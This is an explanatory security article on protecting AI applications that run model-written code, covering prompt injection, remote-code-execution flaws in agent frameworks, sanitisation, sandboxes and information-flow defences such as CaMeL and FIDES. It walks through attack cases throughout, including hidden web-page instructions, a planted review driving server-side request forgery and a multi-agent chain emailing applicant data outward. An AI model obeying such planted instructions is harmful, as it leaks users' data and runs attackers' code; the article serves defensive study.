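# Securing AI systems that run code: input sanitisation, WebAssembly sandboxes, enclaves and endpoint authentication

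## How does text become running code, and who could abuse it?

A large language model responds to text with more text, which can include program code. Many applications, including data-analysis assistants and coding agents, now use a model to write code and then run it, usually without a person reading it first. This is useful because a model can take seconds to write a short program that adds up a million spreadsheet rows exactly. But it also means that strangers can influence what a computer does, because some of the text the model receives comes from them.

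Developers can defend such an application at several points. They can sanitise data, which means converting, checking or encoding it so that the next component does not run it as a command. They can run the code in a sandbox, which limits what a program can read, change or contact. WebAssembly, a portable instruction format, is one way to build one. They can place the work in an enclave, a region that the processor protects from the machine's operator. They can also control who may call the endpoint, the network address that receives requests to run the code.

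### One request from start to finish

A user of a charting assistant might upload a spreadsheet of sales by region, paste in a link to a web page of population figures, and ask for a chart of sales per head.

1. The user's browser sends the question, the spreadsheet and the link to the application's server. Data passes here from the user to the developer. The user may not have written all of it, since a colleague or a supplier could have filled in half the spreadsheet.
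2. The server fetches the web page. Text under the control of the page's author is now inside the application.
3. The application builds a prompt, the text it will send to the model. It joins the developer's own instructions to the question, the column names, a few sample rows and the text of the page. The prompt then goes to the model, which often runs on another company's machines.
4. The model returns a Python program. The developer's server holds it now, but everyone whose words went into the prompt may have shaped it.
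5. The server hands the program to a Python interpreter, which runs it. Without a sandbox, the program can do whatever the application can do: open its files, use its passwords, contact other machines. If the server is rented, a cloud company also has control over everything on it.
6. The application sends the chart and a line of explanation back to the user's browser, which displays them.

*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) describes nearly the same route in apps built on frameworks such as LangChain, a library that connects models to other software. The framework writes the prompt, receives the code and runs it, so the user has no direct contact with the model.

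Security engineers analyse a route like this by its sources and sinks. A source is a place where untrusted input enters, and untrusted input is any data that someone outside the application could have written or altered. A sink is a component that acts on what it receives. The question, the spreadsheet and the web page all bring untrusted input into the chart assistant. The Python interpreter is the most dangerous sink. The browser is another, since it may run a script hidden in the explanation if the application has not encoded the text properly. The component that fetches web pages is also a sink, since it may request any address the user supplies, including one inside the company's own network.

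The model's output also counts as untrusted input. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* explains that the model follows instructions from an untrusted source, so the code it writes deserves no more trust than that source. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) traces the same pattern through databases, page templates and browsers. It concludes that the model usually carries an attacker's influence to a component that would have been unsafe anyway, rather than creating the flaw itself. The paper's analysis leaves out applications that run generated code, which are harder to secure. A developer can repair a careless database query, but the interpreter in the chart assistant has to accept code because running code is the product's purpose.

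### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's or developer's. In the direct form, the attacker is the user. *Generative AI Models* (2024) describes an example in which a web application solves mathematical problems by running model-written code. An attacker words a problem so that the model writes a program that encrypts a connected database or returns its contents.

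In the indirect form, the attacker needs no access to the application. They put instructions where a model is likely to read them later, such as on a web page, in an email or in a code repository. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and found that instructions on a web page could steer the chat assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser even when the human reader could not see them. In the chart assistant, whoever wrote the population page could hide a sentence telling the model to write code that also sends the sales figures elsewhere. The user would ask an innocent question and might still get a good chart.

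Companies as well as criminals can plant such text. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud had been sending AI agents prompts designed to obtain local data and the agents' operating instructions. The company described the practice as an anti-abuse measure and said it would stop. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reports a case in which researchers used llms.txt, a guidance file that websites publish for AI systems, to get agents to run code.

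Engineers new to prompt injection tend to compare it with SQL injection, a database attack dating from the 1990s. A website that pastes a visitor's text into a database command lets the visitor write part of the command. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing the command's structure before the visitor's text arrives, so the database can only treat the text as a value. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this works because SQL has a grammar and a parser can tell command from data. Ordinary language has no grammar that separates the two, and models learn in training to follow instructions wherever they appear.

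In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C attributes the problem to how a model processes text. The model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the tokens so far, and nothing in that calculation marks some tokens as instructions and others as data. Developers try to add this distinction, for example by putting labels or markers around outside text. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates these as useful engineering practices that don't create a hard security boundary.

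There is now an attempt to prove that no such boundary is possible. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start from the way a model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. A given token gets the same numbers whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. Suppose that an observer sees one of the model's internal representations and has to guess whether trusted or untrusted text produced it, with both equally likely. The lowest error rate that any method of guessing can reach is

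P = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At a distance of 0.9 the best possible guesser is still wrong 5% of the time, and the error reaches zero only when the sets never overlap.

Raw embeddings of trusted and untrusted text certainly overlap, since both contain words like "the" and "write". Deeper in the network, the representations also reflect position and context, and Pant and colleagues assume the overlap there without proving it. The theorem also concerns a narrower property than safety from prompt injection, namely that decisions such as whether to use a tool stay the same when someone merely re-encodes the same content. A model could have this property and still obey a plainly worded instruction on a web page, so the theorem supports the general worry without quite settling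 it. Its list of exceptions is probably more useful to a developer, because it includes systems in which a mechanism outside the model decides what tools may do.

David C advises developers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its privileges. Developers should therefore ask what would happen if an attacker had direct access to every tool the model can use. For the chart assistant, this means assuming that anyone who can get text into the prompt can run Python on the server.

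### Five sources of harm

The most obvious potential attacker is the user. A paying customer of the chart assistant may want other customers' spreadsheets, or the secret key the application uses to pay for its model. Liu and colleagues showed, on local copies of vulnerable apps, that a user who gains control of the server can rewrite the app's main file, change the answers other people receive and collect the keys they type in.

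An attacker who writes third-party content, such as a web page or some cells of a spreadsheet, never logs in. Instead, a legitimate user brings the text into the system. That user is then a victim, and the server records a normal request from their account.

The model can also cause harm without an attacker. It may write a program that overwrites the wrong file or never finishes, and the interpreter will run it just as it would run a malicious program. It may also take a step that nobody wanted in order to complete the task.

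A stranger on the network may bypass the chat window and send a request straight to the endpoint that runs code, without needing prompt injection. One of the flaws that Liu and colleagues found, in the framework Langflow, let an attacker do this by sending a POST request to an endpoint meant for validating code.

The last source is the operator of the machine, often a cloud company, or an intruder who has taken over an administrator's account at the operator. On ordinary hardware, the operator can read any program's memory, including the sales figures the chart assistant is working on.

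| Source of harm | Sanitisation | WebAssembly sandbox | Enclave | Endpoint authentication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Partly | Limits damage | No | Partly |
| Author of third-party content | Partly | Limits damage | No | No |
| The model's own mistakes or unwanted actions | Partly | Limits damage | No | No |
| Stranger on the network | Little | Limits damage | No | Yes |
| Operator of the machine | No | No | Yes | No |

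A sandbox protects the host (the software and machine that run a program) from the guest (the program inside), whereas an enclave protects the guest from the host. Authentication establishes who is calling. It blocks unauthorised callers but doesn't protect against a hostile web page that a real customer has linked to. No entry in the table covers a page that gives false population figures, which would make the chart wrong even if every component worked as designed.

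### How researchers first measured the problem

Liu and colleagues made the first systematic count using LLMSmith, a tool they built to look for remote code execution flaws, which let someone elsewhere run code of their choice on a machine. LLMSmith starts at the sinks, the Python functions that execute code, and traces the chain of calls backwards through a framework's source until it reaches a function that an app developer would use directly. The researchers then checked each chain by hand.

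The study found 51 chains and 20 vulnerabilities across 11 frameworks. Nineteen of the vulnerabilities allowed code execution, and one allowed an attacker to read and write files. The usual cause was that the framework passed the model's code to an execution function without checking it. Framework developers confirmed 17 of the vulnerabilities. The study's final version, from 2024, reports 13 resulting CVE identifiers, although Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian give the number as 11.

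A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier is a catalogue number for one publicly known flaw, made up of a year and a serial number. It lets the finder, the software's maker and its users be sure they mean the same flaw. Many records also carry a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). A US non-profit, FIRST, owns the system, and scores of 9.0 or more count as critical, according to *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Six of the LLMSmith identifiers scored 9.8. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) warns that the base score measures a flaw's severity, not its risk. Users still have to work out whether anyone is likely to exploit the flaw on a particular server.

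Liu and colleagues also tested 51 public apps that might use the vulnerable functions. They first checked which apps ran code at all, because a model can output a plausible result for a program that it never ran. They used tasks such as computing the hash (a scrambled fingerprint) of a random string, which the models of the time could not do without running code. Twenty apps passed. The team successfully attacked 17 of the 51. Sixteen ran the team's commands, and one let the team inject database commands. The team could take lasting control of the server in 14 cases and obtain full administrator rights in four.

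The attacks succeeded against a third of the apps, but the researchers had chosen apps that were likely to be vulnerable, so the result is weak evidence of how common the problem was. Of the 34 apps that resisted, 13 were malfunctioning and 10 could not run code. Only two were safe because of protection around code execution. Both used Pyodide, the standard Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly, to run the code in the user's browser instead of on the server.

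Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, gathered 2,888 recorded vulnerabilities from 230 open-source components of AI software, and five researchers sorted them by hand. Only 41 require a model to take part in the attack. The researchers left out doubtful cases, so the true number may be somewhat higher, but most flaws in AI software are plainly conventional. However, 51.2% of the 41 are rated critical. In the largest group, 20 of the 41, the application runs code or an expression that the model generated.

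Flowise, a drag-and-drop tool for building model applications, has a component that closely resembles the chart assistant. It answers questions about spreadsheet files by having a model write Python. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41264* (2026), an advisory of 21 April, describes a flaw in this component that let outsiders run code without logging in, and attributes it to a lack of proper sandboxing. Zero Day Initiative's *Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes another flaw in the same component, reported to the makers of Flowise two days after that advisory. This time the component checked the model's code against a denylist, a list of what to refuse, but a prompt injection could get the model to write code that passed the check.

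OSV's *CVE-2026-70477* (2026) gives the second flaw a CVSS score of 9.5. An attacker can exploit it over the network without an account or any action by anyone else, and can seriously damage both the vulnerable system and others connected to it. The score is below 10 because the attack is complex and depends on conditions in the target that the attacker does not control. The interpreter was also Pyodide, but here it ran on the server, in an environment OSV describes as "unsandboxed". Flowise fixed the flaw in version 3.1.3.

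## How are inputs sanitised from end to end?

The second Flowise flaw arose in a component that checked untrusted text only after the model had turned it into Python. In end-to-end sanitisation, each time data moves from one component to the next, the application tests whatever a fixed rule can decide, such as whether a cell holds a number, and encodes the data for the receiving component.

Fixed rules are deterministic, so the same input always gets the same answer, however cleverly it is worded. But they check the form of an input, whereas prompt injection depends on meaning. Validation cannot protect a model from valid text that contains malicious instructions, as Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) point out in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a study of a standard for connecting models to tools. Judging meaning requires a detector, which can be wrong, so deterministic checks aim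 to limit where such text can reach.

### What to check at each stage

The chart assistant first decodes the user's question as UTF-8, the standard encoding for text, and rejects it if it is invalid or too long. It then normalises the characters, because Unicode, the character set that UTF-8 encodes, often allows the same text to be written in two ways. The "ô" in "Côte" can be one character or a plain "o" followed by a combining accent. The two look identical on screen, but a program comparing them treats them as different. A standard procedure, NFC, converts both to the single character. A stronger one, NFKC, also replaces stylistic variants such as full-width letters, but it changes "m²" to "m2", so it suits identifiers better than prose. Neither procedure merges a Latin "a" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same.

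Unicode also contains invisible characters, including zero-width spaces and a set of "tag" characters that mirrors the ordinary alphabet. A model may still read them, so a person could approve a sentence without seeing a second one hidden inside it. The application can reject all invisible characters in a short field such as a region name. Free text needs more care because Persian, Hindi and many emoji rely on some of these characters.

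The uploaded spreadsheet needs a strict parser. A modern Excel file is a compressed archive of XML documents, and a tiny archive can expand enormously, so the application limits the file's size both before and after decompression. It turns off external entities, an XML feature that lets a document pull in other files. It rejects macros and reads cell values instead of formulas. Each column must match a declared type. For example, sales must be finite numbers in a plausible range, and region names must be short. Finally, the application writes the accepted values to a new, simple file and discards the original, so that no later component can parse the upload differently.

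The application first checks the web page's address. A machine usually refers to itself as 127.0.0.1, but the same address can be written as one long number or hidden behind an ordinary-looking name. The application therefore parses the link, looks up the name and tests the resulting numerical address, rejecting internal ones as Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend. It repeats the test at every redirect and connects to the address it tested, because a second lookup could give a different answer. The assistant needs only the page's table of regions and populations, so it can extract that, require the populations to be whole numbers and discard the prose.

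Results from other tools deserve the same suspicion, since a trustworthy search tool can return text that an outsider wrote. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four popular general-purpose agents and found that all of them put trusted and untrusted data into one shared model context, so one tool's output can influence how the model calls the next. The researchers suggest giving each tool call a separate context with only the data it needs, and recording where that data came from.

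The software running a model can also restrict the model's output to a schema, a formal description of the fields and types the output may contain. This technique, called constrained decoding, permits only tokens that keep the output within the schema. Fixed rules can check that generated code is valid Python and under a size limit, but passing these checks shows little about what the code will do.

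When the model calls a tool, the application checks the arguments against a schema too and rejects any it does not recognise. An argument may be valid even though the user has no right to supply it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a shop's chatbot that looked up any order number in the right format and gave users other customers' email and delivery addresses. The fix is to search only the user's own orders.

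After the program has run, the application limits the size of its output and accepts a chart only in the expected image format. The output is still untrusted, because the program read untrusted cells. Error messages can also contain untrusted text, which is easy to overlook. Many assistants send errors back to the model so that it can repair its program, and when Python fails to convert text to a number, the error message includes that text. This can expose the model to a cell that the application had kept out of the prompt. Sending back only the error type and line number prevents this, although it may make the mistake harder for the model to repair.

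### One cell on its way to the chart

Suppose one row of the spreadsheet gives sales for "Provence & Côte d'Azur", but a supplier's software has stored the accent as a separate character and left a zero-width space at the end. These differences are accidental, but the population page uses the ordinary spelling, so a program that compared the two names directly would find no match and leave the region off the chart. On upload, the assistant normalises the accent and removes the invisible space before looking the name up in its list of regions.

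The safe sequence is to decode an input once, normalise it to its standard, or canonical, form, check it, and pass on exactly the value that passed. This order matters because a check applies only to the value it examined. If the application normalised the value after checking it, it could use a different string from the one it approved. Attackers exploit this by writing forbidden input in a form that the check does not recognise but a later component converts back.

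The name could next enter the prompt, where no encoding can guarantee that a model will treat it as data. The assistant can avoid this problem by leaving the name out. It tells the model that the file has a text column called "region" and a numeric column called "sales", using its own names in place of the supplier's headings. The finished program reads the cells when it runs. If the program fails on this row, the model receives only the type of error and the line number.

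Other components each need the name in a different form:

| Destination | What could go wrong | What the application does |
|---|---|---|
| SQL database | The apostrophe ends the text early, and the rest becomes part of the query | Sends the name as a query parameter |
| Operating-system command | A shell treats "&" as the end of one command | Passes the program's name and arguments as an array, without a shell |
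| Web address | "&" separates one parameter from the next | Writes it as `%26` |
| Web page | The browser may read "&" as the start of a character code | Writes it as `&amp;` |
| Page template | The template engine runs any expression that it finds in the template | Keeps the template fixed and supplies the name as a value |
| Python source | The apostrophe may end a string | Has the program read the name from a data file |

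A single filter at the entrance cannot do all this. Deleting the ampersand and the apostrophe would corrupt a legitimate name. Encoding the ampersand for a web page would put `&amp;` in the database and in the chart's label. The filter would also have to run before anyone knew where the name would be used.

Language models add a further difficulty because they can transform text. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a demonstration against DeepSeek's chat interface in which an attacker gave the model an encoded web script and asked for it to be decoded. The request contained nothing that looked like a script. The page displayed the reply without escaping it, and the browser ran the script, which could read the user's login token. A filter on incoming text cannot cover every transformation a model might perform, but escaping the reply just before display would have stopped the script from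 running, however it got there.

Some sinks need more than encoding. Query parameters protect a database when the developer wrote the query, but not when the model writes the whole query. For that case, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend a read-only database account, a list of permitted tables, and a parser that rejects destructive operations. An argument array keeps a shell from splitting a value into two commands, but the program that receives the value may still treat it as an option if it starts with a hyphen, so the schema should reject such values.

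### Web attacks that pass through a model

In an August 2026 study, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian catalogued eight classes of web attack that can pass through a model and found documented cases of five: SQL injection, cross-site scripting (the DeepSeek flaw), template injection, command injection, and missing ownership checks of the kind that exposed the shop's orders. In the template injection case, an application passed the model's reply to a template engine as the template, which let an attacker run commands on the server. In the command injection case, text planted in a code repository could lead a coding assistant to add a second command to a request for Amazon's cloud tools, and the server handling the request would run both.

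The researchers constructed the other three classes by analogy. The first uses XML external entities. The second is cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended. Such a request might write a false payment address into an assistant's long-term memory, where it would do no harm until the user asked how to pay someone. The third is server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to contact an address that outsiders cannot reach. The researchers chose this class for an experiment.

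The researchers built TicketOracle, a test application that answers questions about concerts. Its model has one tool, which takes any web address and returns what it finds there. The application's administrative interface accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. This blocks outsiders but not the assistant, which runs on the same machine. The researchers deliberately left out any check on the addresses passed to the tool.

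In four of the five scenarios, the attacker types into the chat to find out whether a port is open, read users' records, change data such as user accounts, or make a similar change through an address that returns an empty reply. Because that reply is empty, only the server's log shows whether the change worked. In the fifth scenario, the attacker hides an instruction in a concert review, and an ordinary user then asks what people thought of the concert. The team ran ten trials for each model in April 2026. The table gives the number of successful attacks out of ten.

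| Model | Probe a port | Read records | Change data | Change data, empty reply | Planted review, hardened prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

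The hardened prompt in the last column listed the permitted addresses, with an instruction to refuse all others. It stopped every direct attack on every model. With the ordinary prompt, the planted review had succeeded six times against Llama and five times against GPT-oss. With the hardened prompt, it succeeded ten times against Llama and never against GPT-oss. The researchers conclude that the same defence blocked the attack on one model and amplified it on another. However, they had also added a sentence to the review claiming that the list of permitted addresses had changed, which may account for the rise for Llama.

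The zeros for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 are encouraging but weak evidence of resistance. Each set of ten trials ran within one conversation, so an early refusal could influence later trials. Even if the trials were independent, an attack that works 26% of the time would have about a 5% chance of failing all ten. The researchers also did not try to tune their wording to the models that resisted.

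Their recommended fixes cover the prompt, the model, the application and the network. They give most weight to the application because its checks work even if the model ignores its instructions. TicketOracle gave the model its list of permitted addresses as an instruction and relied on the model to follow it. In the safer design, the model supplies only a concert's identifier and the application builds the address. A planted review could then, at worst, make the assistant look up the wrong concert. The administrative interface should also require a login, and network rules should block internal addresses in case the other checks fail.

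### Labels that travel with data

Suppose the user asks the chart assistant to email the finished chart to the sales manager, whose address is in the spreadsheet. A supplier could have replaced that address with their own. The replacement would pass every check on its form because it is a valid email address, so the system also needs to consider where the address came from.

Taint tracking records this by marking data when it enters and carrying the mark over to anything computed from it. Information-flow control adds rules about where marked data may go. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a paper from Microsoft, use two kinds of label. An integrity label is either trusted or untrusted. A confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data. When a program combines two values x and y, the result is untrusted if either of them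 was, and its readers are those who could read both:

readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If only the sales team may read the sales figures and anyone may read the population page, then only the sales team may read sales per head, which is calculated from both. Sales per head is also untrusted, because a stranger wrote the population page.

Language models make the tracking harder, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of a prompt influenced the answer. The cautious rule is to give the answer the combined label of everything in the prompt. One hostile email then makes the whole conversation untrusted, so designers try to keep untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions.

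Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed pairing a privileged model, which takes the user's request and can use tools, with a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text and has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's output only by name, so it can have the application display "email summary 1" without reading it.

An attacker can still change the data used in the privileged model's plan. For example, a user might ask an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The quarantined model has to find Bob's address in the meeting notes, and an attacker who can edit the notes can get it to return a different address. The assistant then follows the privileged model's original plan but sends the document to the attacker.

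### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, closes this gap by combining the two models with labels. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how it works. CaMeL would handle Bob's document as follows.

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the notes, extract Bob's address and the document's name, fetch the document, send it.
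2. CaMeL's own interpreter runs the program. It stores the notes in a variable that the privileged model never reads.
3. To extract the address, the program calls the quarantined model, which must return something in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and its permitted readers, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) summarises the scheme. Bob's address inherits the tags of the notes. CaMeL's designers call these tags capabilities, although elsewhere in security a capability is a grant of access.
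5. Before each tool call, the interpreter consults a policy. If the address came from the notes and is not one that the user already trusts, the interpreter can ask the user before sending anything.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting guarantee control-flow integrity. Trusted information alone determines the program, and the program determines which tools can run and in what order. Untrusted data cannot add a branch to the program, but it can affect which existing branch runs and corrupt the values within the plan. For example, a hostile web page could make the quarantined model return an empty summary or a false population figure, and the policy would not block this unless it also governed how the program used that value.

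Willison also notes that the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own machine, so the company that supplies the privileged model never has to see the private data.

The drawback is that the privileged model must write code to process a tool's result before seeing one, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of the result's format to every tool. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The team ran CaMeL without any policies, so this loss comes entirely from planning without seeing results.

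*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on policies halves the number of tasks CaMeL completes in the banking part of AgentDojo, the usual benchmark for these defences. AgentDojo gives an agent 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings (an office workspace, travel, banking and the chat program Slack) and plants hostile instructions in the data that the agent's tools return.

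*SecureClaw* (2026) tests an adapted version of CaMeL on the whole benchmark. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, against 59 for the paper's own system. Because the paper presents a competing system, its adaptation may not show CaMeL at its best. But Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *AutoDojo*, using attacks that another model rewrote after seeing which ones worked. Of the ten defences they tested, CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed on four of five models.

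### FIDES

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model calls a tool and uses the result to choose its next step. It hides only the results that would make the conversation's security label more restrictive.

Suppose a user asks an agent to read their latest emails and create a calendar entry if one of them requests a meeting. The mailbox tool returns the emails with a label on each field. FIDES compares each label with that of the conversation so far. It shows the model any trusted fields and replaces the untrusted ones, such as the body of an email, with variable names. The model can pass a variable to another tool by name, and FIDES fills in the contents when the call is made.

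Here the planning model needs some information about the contents, so it has an isolated second model check whether any email requests a meeting and restricts the answer to yes or no. The planning model is allowed to read that answer. An attacker can flip it, but one bit is too small to hold an instruction. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the date and guests into another variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar without reading.

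FIDES applies two basic policies before a tool call. It allows a consequential action only if trusted data led to it, and it allows information to be sent only to people who are permitted to read it under its label. A policy can also set different rules for different arguments. For example, it can require a message's recipient to be trusted but allow untrusted text in the body.

For confidentiality, the researchers prove a property called explicit secrecy, which rules out forbidden direct copying of secret data into places an attacker can see. It does not cover what an attacker could infer from which tools the agent calls or from timing. In their view, preventing every such inference would require banning almost any public action after the agent had read something secret.

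In the AgentDojo tests, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a simple agent with no defences. FIDES let through 21 with its policies switched off and none with them on. The benchmark's automatic scoring counted three successes with the policies on, but the team inspected these and excluded them as misjudged or as actions that the policy allows. The absence of successful attacks is also partly due to the set-up, because the researchers marked as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks use, whereas a real developer has to guess where an attacker will write.

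Averaged over the four settings, the undefended agent completed 84% of ordinary tasks and FIDES with its policies completed 50%. In the paper's headline result, that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, the basic agent is a simple one under the same kind of policy checks, which completed 42%. With o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES's advantage over that agent grew to 16%.

### Gaps and successors

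Garby and colleagues found two ways for secrets to escape CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program changes a variable only if an account balance is low. When the balance is high, the line that changes the variable never runs, so CaMeL doesn't label the variable as secret, yet its unchanged value reveals that the balance is high. The second leak occurs when ordinary Python code outside the interpreter retries a blocked program. Each block reveals one bit about the secret, so an attacker who can provoke enough retries can recover all of it.

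Their alternative is LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label. A proof checked by the software Lean shows that changing secret inputs cannot alter the probabilities of public results, except by affecting whether the agent's program finishes. A similar guarantee keeps untrusted inputs from affecting trusted results. A programmer can override a label, but only through an explicit command that a reviewer can find. An agent written in LLMbda completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL without its policies, and it resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs.

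Peters-Gill and colleagues tested several CaMeL agents working together. They asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack, and they planted an instruction in the applicant database. The database agent and the coordinator both treated the instruction as data. But the coordinator then pasted the summary into its request to a third agent. That agent took the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address, even though each agent had kept to its own guarantee.

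Their fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and never with multi-CaMeL. Nearly all the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence, so this benchmark cannot measure what CaMeL adds to the strongest models. The researchers caution that better attacks might get through.

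*CaMeLoT* adds a check on the whole plan before the plan starts. The check uses temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, such as "this step must always come before that one".

### When labels spread too far

An old objection to information-flow control is that labels only become more restrictive. When data is combined, the result inherits the distrust attached to its sources and fewer people may read it, until the system permits very little. With policy checks on, the completion rate of Costa and colleagues' simple agent fell from 93% to 20% on the Slack tasks and from 99% to 38% on the banking tasks, because reading a single untrusted message disqualified everything after it.

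The most direct defence is to hide untrusted values in variables, as FIDES does. With its own policies on, FIDES completed 48% of the Slack tasks and 53% of the banking tasks. Restricting each answer to k options helps further, because the answer then carries at most log₂ k bits, or two bits for four options. However, these bits add up over a long conversation. Garby and colleagues also warn that a reviewer cannot tell from a given run whether a value that passed through such an exception was harmless or a real leak.

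People can also approve an action that the policy would block. Willison doubts that this will work for long, since users who are constantly asked for approval start saying yes to everything. He is also wary of any design that needs ordinary users to think about security policies.

Another response is to give up some usefulness deliberately. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere who recommend designs that prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks. They would exclude tasks such as doing everything on a to-do list at some web address. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) lists such requests among those that two-model designs cannot handle, because the untrusted page specifies the steps. These requests were also the most dangerous in Ma and colleagues' AutoDojo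 tests, where fixed attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside content, compared with 64% or less for more specific requests. The user has in effect given control to whoever can edit the page, so a system that refuses is arguably working as it should.

Narrower rules may interfere less with ordinary tasks. The AutoDojo tests included ROPE, which checks whether the sensitive arguments of a tool call trace back to the user. ROPE reduced ordinary task completion by at most 7 points and kept attack success at or below 11% for every kind of request. Some of the same researchers designed both ROPE and the test, so the result needs independent replication.

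The chart assistant is a good candidate for this approach because the user names the action and the spreadsheet supplies only values. A model can write the program from the request and the application's own column names, without reading anything from the supplier or the web page, so neither can influence the code. A hostile customer can still ask for a harmful program, and no label restricts that request, because CaMeL and FIDES both treat the user's request as trusted.

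## Can harmful text or code be recognised before it runs?

CaMeL and FIDES limit what hostile text can do without having to recognise it. Many developers also try to detect attacks. The chart assistant could examine text before the model reads it, and the finished program before the interpreter runs it.

### Protecting the model from hostile text

The simplest approach changes only the prompt. The developer puts delimiters around untrusted text, such as a web page or a tool's result, to show the model where it begins and ends. In Spotlighting, a well-known version, the developer also tells the model not to obey any instructions inside the marked text. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.

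In injection-resistant training, developers plant hostile instructions in practice tasks and reward the model for finishing the user's task without following them. Many also teach the model to prioritise the developer's instructions over the user's, and both over anything a tool returns.

A classifier, or detector, is a separate, usually small model trained on both harmless text and known attacks. It scores each piece of outside text before the main model reads it, and the application withholds any text that scores above a chosen threshold. Classifiers are the easiest of these defences to adopt because developers can add one without changing the main model.

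### Attackers who adapt

Most early tests used static attacks, a fixed list of hostile texts written without regard to the defence. A real attacker can try something, see what happens and try again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against such adaptive attacks. Some aim to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers for themselves, and the rest aim to stop prompt injection. In the method used most often against the injection defences, a model proposed hostile texts, a program scored how close each one came to succeeding, and the model revised the best of them.

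| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Delimiters | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Injection-resistant training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a harmless request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

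The success rate of static attacks had been as low as 1% against the two prompt-based methods and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Stacking several classifiers did not stop the adaptive attacks either. Many of the successful texts read like ordinary office procedures, so a classifier could not have rejected them without also rejecting a lot of legitimate text.

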